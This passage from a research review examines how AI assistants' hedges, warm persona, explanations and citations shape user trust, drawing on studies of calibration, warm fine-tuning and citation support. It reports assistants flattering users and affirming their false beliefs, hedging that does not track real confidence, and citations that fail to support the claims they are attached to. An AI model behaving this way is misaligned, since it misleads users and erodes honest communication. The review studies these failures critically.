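A larger experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found no clear effect on trust. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a two-minute video of an emergency worker asking a chatbot about a fire. The chatbot used either humanlike or machine-like language. Some viewers received no information about its reliability, some learned that it was about 75% correct, and others learned this and also saw its more and less certain statements in different shades of blue. Average trust was between 4.7 and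 5.0 out of 7 in all six groups, and neither the language nor the information about reliability made a significant difference. However, viewers of the humanlike chatbot remembered fewer details of the video if they had received information about the chatbot's reliability.

This null result has several possible explanations. The participants only watched someone else use the chatbot, and they saw uncertainty expressed through numbers and colours instead of hedges. People who were told nothing about the chatbot's reliability guessed that it was right about 69% of the time, so being told "75%" gave the other participants little reason to think differently. Only 62% of those who got both the figure and the colours recalled receiving any information about reliability.

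If expressing doubt does make an assistant seem honest, the kind of hedge determines whether users benefit. When an assistant hedges the claims it is more likely to get wrong, its unhedged claims deserve some extra trust. An assistant that hedges only to sound modest can gain a reputation for candour while making just as many mistakes, so its hedges reassure users without making them safer. Users seem poorly placed to tell the difference. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment were random, but 102 of the 186 people who saw them thought the system was unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only a few suspected motives such as wanting "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

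### Testing whether the words match the model's confidence

An assistant's wording can fail to warn users of an error for two reasons. The model may have no internal sign that it is wrong, or it may have one that its wording hides, as the probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study suggested. Researchers test for the second problem by comparing the wording with the model's own confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) took this approach from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024).

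They first split an answer into separate claims. A second model rates how decisive the wording of each claim is, from 0 to 1. The researchers then have the original model answer the same question 20 more times and count how often the new answers support each claim. If 12 of the 20 support it and the rest contradict it, the model's confidence in the claim is 0.6. The score for an answer with N claims is:

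Faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σₙ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|

A claim with decisiveness of 0.95 and confidence of 0.6 would score 0.65. To compare models, the researchers give each level of confidence equal weight when averaging scores, so that a model can't do well just by getting easy questions. On this measure, a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. The 16 models they tested, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 with no special instructions. With the best of several simple instructions to express doubt, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

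The improvement is hard to interpret because a model that sounded exactly half-sure about everything would score 0.75, higher than all of those averages. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, without hedging in better places. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models sounded more decisive on sets of questions where they were more confident, and for most models the relationship was weak.

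A model might use hedges such as "perhaps" differently from people but consistently enough that users could learn what it means by them. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they sampled more answers to calculate the model's average confidence in sentences containing it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on the same type of task and 0.26 on a different type. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were nearly interchangeable because its average confidence varied little between them, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of the mean.

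Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Leaving out unhedged sentences lowered the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of such models may learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but little from whether that hedge is "probably" or "I believe".

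Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that training models to reason step by step before answering did not in itself bring their wording closer to their confidence. Instructions that had helped other models mostly failed with these. The researchers also measured confidence in three ways, using a model's internal states, its word probabilities and repeated sampling. On a set of very hard expert questions, these methods put the average confidence of one model, QwQ-32B, at 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively. Measured confidence thus depends partly on the method, and the choice of method can affect whether researchers judge a model's words to be faithful.

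### Percentages and the meaning of "likely"

Even a well-placed hedge can fail if the reader takes it to mean something else. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a human reader assumes about 65%. The underlying study, *An evaluation of estimative uncertainty in large language models*, covered older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

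Newer results are more encouraging. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 11 expressions of probability into numbers. The averages were close to those from 20 studies of people, but generally a little higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. But a model that interprets these expressions much as people do may still use them in the wrong places. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimated the probabilities associated with GPT-4o's hedges on a set of science questions, and got 0.71 for "I think" and 0.36 for "very likely", the reverse of what most readers would expect. Its estimate for "likely" was zero, which suggests that some of these figures rest on few examples.

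A larger problem is that people interpret the same words differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, though each is fairly consistent over time. In a Scottish study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, members of the public put "likely" anywhere from below 10% to 100%, and ten of the 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. An assistant that used these words exactly as the average reader understands them could therefore still mislead many of its users.

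Percentages avoid this ambiguity and are easier to check against the share of answers that turn out to be right. But communicators commonly prefer words, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). A percentage is also no use if it never changes, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Words are not always the worse signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared hedges, stated percentages and the probabilities models assign to words, and recommended hedges as a practical tool. Training can improve the percentages that models state, as a later section explains.

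When a statement of uncertainty combines words and numbers, their order can affect how people interpret it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people given "unlikely [20% chance]" tended to choose outcomes at the extreme end of the range or beyond it, much as they did with "unlikely" alone. With "20% chance [unlikely]", answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

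### Too much doubt

Hedging every answer would be a poor way to make an assistant safer, because it can lead people to disregard correct answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began with "I'm sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If people treated every answer like the last group, an assistant that was right 80 times out of 100 would see them use about three of its right answers. In the medical experiment, people still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers, but those answers came with explanations and sources, and the figure includes people who reached the same conclusion on their own. The harm from hedging therefore varies widely with wording and setting, and is greatest when users have no other source and go without an answer that would have helped.

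Users may stop noticing hedges, or never notice them. In *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of medical advice, participants rated chatbots as confident even when the wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". When an assistant hedges every answer, people have good reason to skip the hedges, as they do with a standing disclaimer, so the same words no longer work as a warning when an answer needs one.

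Displays of uncertainty can replace checking. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking the doubtful parts of an AI's output. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on the relationships between things in the answer led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI, including on its information about its own uncertainty. These users treated the marks as a substitute for looking things up, which is safe only if the marks are in the right places.

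## Warmth and friendly persona

A friendly manner affects what users think of the assistant itself. Many assistants greet people, praise their questions, sympathise with their troubles and offer more help at the end. Companies encourage this. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users. Companion apps such as Replika go further and market the assistant as a friend.

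### Why friendliness looks like good intent

Psychologists have found that people judge each other largely on competence (whether someone can do what they set out to do) and warmth (whether they intend to help or harm). Ibrahim and colleagues extend this idea to AI by defining a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions. Typical signs are sympathy, words like "we" and "us", casual language, and validation of the user's feelings.

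Trusting a person because they are friendly is often reasonable. Someone who is kind to you probably cares how things turn out, and so has a reason to get the facts right before giving advice. People can fake kindness, but it takes effort, and acquaintances eventually notice if no help follows. An assistant's friendly tone comes from its training and instructions, and takes no effort to maintain. It may show that the maker wants to please customers, but it is hardly evidence that the assistant's advice, such as a drug dose, is correct.

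Friendly wording could harm users by making them more likely to accept an answer, even if its content stays the same. Training a model to be friendly could also change the content. Researchers can test for a change in acceptance by showing people the same answers in different tones. To test for a change in content, they need only compare the models' answers to questions with known answers. If both changes happen, their effects multiply. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and users accept half of those, or 10 wrong answers. If a friendlier version gets 27 wrong and users accept 60% of those, they accept about 16 wrong answers.

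### Sycophancy

The most likely change in content is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. In a person, the word implies a wish for approval, so Ibrahim and colleagues define it for models as output that affirms a user's stated belief whether or not the belief is correct. They measure it by asking each question with and without a wrong answer attached, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A model that gets both versions wrong may lack the information, but if it is right only when the user offers no opinion, the opinion has changed its answer.

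Agreement is reassuring because it resembles a second opinion, but its value depends on how often the assistant disagrees when the user is wrong. If a user is right about 60 of 100 things, an assistant that agrees with 90% of the right beliefs and 20% of the wrong ones will endorse 54 right beliefs and 8 wrong ones. That means 87% of the beliefs it endorses are right. If it agrees with half of the wrong beliefs instead, the figure falls to 73%. If it agrees with everything, the figure is 60%, the same as the user's accuracy without the assistant.

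There are reasons to expect warmth and sycophancy to go together. People soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other to keep the peace, and they find it harder to be blunt with a friend who is struggling. Language models learn from people's writing, so they may learn warmth and accommodation as a single pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness during training.

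### What happens when researchers train models to be warm

To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 responses, from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The sample had equal numbers of refusals, factual questions, creative tasks, technical tasks, requests for advice and other conversations. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each response in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy.

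The researchers trained five models further (fine-tuned them) on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. The models' answers became warmer, as measured by an automatic score that compares how probable a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the conversations and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

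Both versions answered questions from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The estimated average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

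A summary of the study by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives examples of the change. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models identify the claim as a hoax, but a warm model might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm model might invite the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together".

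The researchers then added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. In some versions they also added a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
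| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures are gaps between warm and original models, so they include the extra errors that warm models make on plain questions. Only about 4.5 of the 11.9 points come from adding sadness to the question. About 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs reflect warm models' greater tendency to go along with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

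The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in errors, of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is above the average for each of the four question sets, so it must describe the models and conditions with the largest effects. The 7.43-point figure is a better guide to the typical effect on a plain question.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

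For three of the models, the researchers repeated the training with responses rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations did not in itself cause the extra errors. The researchers also told the original models to be warm, with no extra training. Errors often rose, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning for warmth.

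One weakness is that GPT-4o may have dropped or blurred facts while making the responses friendlier. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If 3% of the messages had lost something important, a random sample of 50 would have about a one in five chance of containing none of them. General damage from rewriting should also have affected the cold models, but comparing the warm models with the cold ones can't rule out damage specific to the warm style.

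All five models date from 2024, and companies may now use more sophisticated training to give their assistants a personality. Messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a false belief may also be rare. However, the problem has occurred in a released product. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality over sycophancy, as a later section describes.

### Whether warmth is really the cause

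Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the earlier study lacked a control trained on the same conversations in their original wording. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same collection and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. They trained one version of each model on the original wording, one on warm wording throughout, and one on wording with a tone chosen to suit the topic. The table shows averages across the three models.

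| Test | Before training | Original wording | Warm throughout | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (correct) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA (correct) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| MedQA (correct) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Counselling answers (average rating) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Accuracy fell in every version, about as much with the original wording as with the warm wording. Shi and colleagues conclude that it fell mainly because the models were trained on long chats but tested on single questions.

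A mismatch between chats and test questions explains Shi and colleagues' own results well, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier ones. It should also have harmed the cold models in the earlier study, which mostly did not get worse. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, and the smallest model in the earlier study was likewise the one that lost general knowledge. Their tests were multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave a model less room to soften a correction than the free-text answers in the earlier study.

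The sycophancy test could also detect little harm from warmth, because the three models already sided with the user in about 94% to 96% of cases before the extra training. A better test would train larger models on the original wording and ask them open questions with and without false beliefs.

Experiments that make a model warm through prompts involve no retraining, so forgetting during training can't explain a loss of accuracy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Some of the drop may be due to the scoring, which required an exact match with the expected answer and might have penalised chatty replies. The same instruction halved one Llama model's score on medical reasoning, from 43% to 22%, but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to reason. A warm prompt can therefore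 make a model less accurate, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

### How a warm tone affects what users accept

A warm model could be just as accurate as a neutral one and still mislead people more. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify* with 199 people who answered six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on the other three, chosen at random. Half of the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten in a friendly style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to explore the topic further at the end.

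Participants earned 10 pence per question and could look things up wherever they liked, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer, so a person with a 40% chance of accepting one from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance with the warm one. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. We would expect this pattern from a feature that makes people more trusting without making the answers more reliable.

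The result is suggestive but not strong. Chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, and the researchers tested several outcomes. Warmth did not measurably reduce participants' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The participants may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension.

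Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Three said it had increased their trust. One of the other four complained that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

Warmth made no clear difference to whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots checked other sources less and asked the experiment's chatbot more follow-up questions, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes. People consulted ordinary websites more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones.

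Checking did not guarantee a better answer, either. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because sources disagree on the questions asked. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. People familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were no more likely to check, but they were more likely to get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

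### When warmth makes no difference or backfires

The same three researchers found no such effect on decisions in another experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a fictional case about a city's flood barriers. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for risks, then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't tailor its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

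Warmth did not detectably change trust in the assistant or decisions about the budget. With every style of assistant, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. When explanations were not tailored, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, and people's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. Praise and emojis may have looked like salesmanship or made the assistant seem less competent. Warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect on confidence was no longer clear after adjusting for length and readability.

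Ordinary assistants are already friendly, which may explain part of the null result. Participants rated even the neutral version 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of warmth, from minimal to medium to maximal, and varied competence in the same way. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, but raising it further made no clear difference. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points. Participants could evidently tell when the chatbot was incompetent, and cared much more about that than about its manner. Users who can't judge competence may be more easily swayed by a friendly tone.

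The effect of warmth may also depend on the stakes. In a student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 people read an assistant's advice to someone facing an online security alert or a disease outbreak. Supportive wording increased trust based on feeling cared for, but this trust predicted following the advice only when the risk was low. Confidence in the assistant's competence was the strongest predictor overall. Participants were judging someone else's problem, so the study may not show how they would react to a risk of their own.

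Some kinds of friendliness put people off. In *CompanionSim* (2026), chatbots that behaved like companions did not gain significantly more emotional trust from an American sample, and people liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots claimed to have a relationship with them. Adding more warmth therefore won't necessarily reassure users, and a designer may already have most of the benefit warmth can provide.

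### A preferred adviser with worse results

In real products, a persona can change both the advice and the user's reaction to it. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied both effects in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Participants played an investor with particular needs, discussed four shares with an assistant and ranked the shares. Each participant did this with two versions of the assistant, an extroverted one that was outgoing and agreeable and a conscientious one that was careful and reserved.

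The researchers compared the rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for random ones. The correlation was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. But participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one). They rated the two almost equally on knowledge.

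The study has become a common example of people trusting a warmer but worse adviser, although its evidence for that is thin. It had only 31 valid participants and did not report the difference in rankings as statistically significant. Emotional trust was clearly higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose investment needs both versions had understood reasonably well. The extroverted adviser also had instructions to be low in conscientiousness, which alone could have made its advice worse. The study used a small model from 2024. It does show that people can prefer an adviser without noticing that it helps them no more than another, and perhaps less.

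### Warmth for people in distress

When someone who is grieving or frightened relies on an assistant for comfort, sympathy can be part of the help, and a cold answer may fail them even if it is accurate. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training on warm wording raised the average rating of answers to mental health questions from 3.7 to 4.3. However, GPT-4o gave the ratings, so they show that the answers read as more supportive but don't measure whether anyone felt or coped better.

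Distressed people also ask factual questions. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to a set of medical problems, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes pointed the user to crisis services instead of answering. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the gap between warm and original models was also among the largest when users expressed sadness. A warm assistant may therefore be most likely to mislead the users who have most to gain from it.

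One possible solution is to vary the tone, which people seem to want anyway. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders. Participants' preferences depended on whether they wanted information, emotional support or feedback. They also reported greater trust in the chatbot, although the sliders gave no indication of whether its answers were right.

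Shi and colleagues tried to train the model to match its tone to the subject. They assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and assigned each subject a tone: direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other versions on warm answers to the same questions. Both kinds of training reduced accuracy much less than training on the old chats had.

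The clearest difference was in honesty, which the researchers tested by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted the beliefs it stated without pressure. Uniform warmth reduced honesty scores in all three models, by 9 to 23 percentage points. Models with a varied tone scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones. The test had only 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern was the same for all three models in the experiment with the old chats. This counts against the claim that warmth is merely a scapegoat, because the uniformly warm models were less honest even when the training material suited the tests.

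Varying the tone did not make the models reliably warm and accurate. Ratings of counselling answers rose slightly for two models and fell for Qwen3, and most medical scores stayed the same or fell by a few points. A separate trial rewarded a single model for empathy. Its answers became more empathetic, but its honesty and recall of facts declined.

Sycophancy was the hardest to change. The best result was for Llama, which resisted the user's opinion in 9.6% of cases after training with a varied tone, up from 3.7%. Among the prompts tested, an instruction to be warm about emotions and direct about facts gave GPT-4o mini its best score on TriviaQA, but even the prompt that most reduced sycophancy left the model siding with the user 89% of the time. Matching the tone to each question can limit the drawbacks of warmth, but a model that agrees with nearly everyone also needs training to disagree.

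## Explanations, citations and displayed reasoning

Explanations, citations and displayed reasoning suggest that an assistant has researched its answer and thought it through. These are good signs in people, because someone who invents an answer has trouble explaining it, naming a source or writing out the steps. But a language model can produce all three about as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Users may still learn something about the answer by opening the link or following the argument, but not by taking its mere presence as a sign of competence, which is the kind of quick rule that Liao and Sundar describe.

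### Explanations with little or no content

In one experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a plain request and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed if the only reason given was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

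*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones that described the calculation, and a third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the others did.

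Groups of ten are too small to do more than suggest an effect. The empty explanations also had some content. One included the claim that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", which, if true, would be a reason to choose the salad. People could also partly tell the difference, since six of the ten given real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten given empty ones.

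A poor explanation can also make people trust a system less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants mostly trusted their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI.

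The most influential of the older studies, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), tested explanations with real content. People made decisions on three datasets with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their decisions. Adding explanations brought no further improvement but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as expected of a reassurance feature.

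### Explanations from language models

Older AI systems typically explained themselves by highlighting the words or measurements that had counted most. Language models write fluent arguments, which may be more persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, such explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent.

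Palod and colleagues then compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

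| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but the table supports this only weakly. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and of right answers by about 14, and full traces did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. Each figure rests on roughly 100 judgements, so chance could produce gaps of up to about 14 points, and even the promising result for two-sided arguments needs a larger study. The safest conclusion is that people shown one-sided explanations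 accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though they had money at stake and knew the AI might be wrong.

A visible rationale sometimes has no measurable effect. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant in a panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of them, the panel included a box headed "Why this analysis" that briefly explained the assistant's output. The box did not reliably raise ratings of the assistant's intelligence, nor of its ability, integrity or good intentions once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One reason may be that a quarter of the people shown the box later reported that the assistant had given no explanation.

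This is good evidence that not every rationale makes an assistant seem clever. It is weaker evidence about overreliance, because the researchers had checked the assistant's output for accuracy and the participants had no answer to accept or reject. A box at the side of a social media page is also easier to ignore than an argument in the middle of an answer someone asked for.

### Citations that few people check

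Unlike an explanation, a citation points to something outside the model, but it can expose a mistake only if someone checks the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a web search had found for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions. The links appeared as small numerals, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over one.

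Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the study found no clear further increase from adding four more. Participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. That count includes moving the mouse over a citation number, so they read the cited pages for even fewer answers. Having five citations did encourage checking, with 58% of that group checking at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one citation per answer.

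The study's own estimates cast doubt on its best-known finding, that even random citations raised trust. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, which is small given a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points on each estimate.

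The gap in trust between relevant and random citations is puzzling because participants could not tell them apart without checking. If every check had lowered trust by a full point, checks on a tenth of the answers would have lowered the average by only 0.1. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups. Ding and colleagues also found lower trust in the answers people checked, which they interpret as doubt leading people to check. People's trust in later answers did not fall noticeably after they checked a random citation.

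### How often citations support the claims

A user who checked the citations would often find that they didn't support the answer. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Answers to high-risk questions, where mistakes could do the most harm, were the most likely to have no citations at all (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

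*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), an audit from the spring, found far fewer problems. It used popular search terms on 19 subjects and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. About 4% contradicted the pages, and 7% concerned something the retrieved text did not cover. The two studies used different questions and automatic judges, and many of the health questions were long and complicated, so neither figure is a general error rate for AI Overviews.

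An AI system's citations can get worse even as its answers become more accurate. An analysis by the AI company Oumi, reported by The Decoder, found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that users could not fully confirm from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%.

Chatbots have similar problems. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people had donated, and ran further tests on recent models. When the assistants had searched the web, 30% to 46% of their claims were supported by the citation directly after them, depending on the system and setting. For many of the remaining claims, the evidence was in another citation in the same answer,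 or in a page that the assistant had found but not cited. But at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search had returned, although they were not necessarily false.

The EBU (2025), an alliance of public broadcasters, found serious sourcing problems in 31% of assistants' answers about news, including missing and misleading attributions. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that assistants often cite an irrelevant page even when a supporting one is available.

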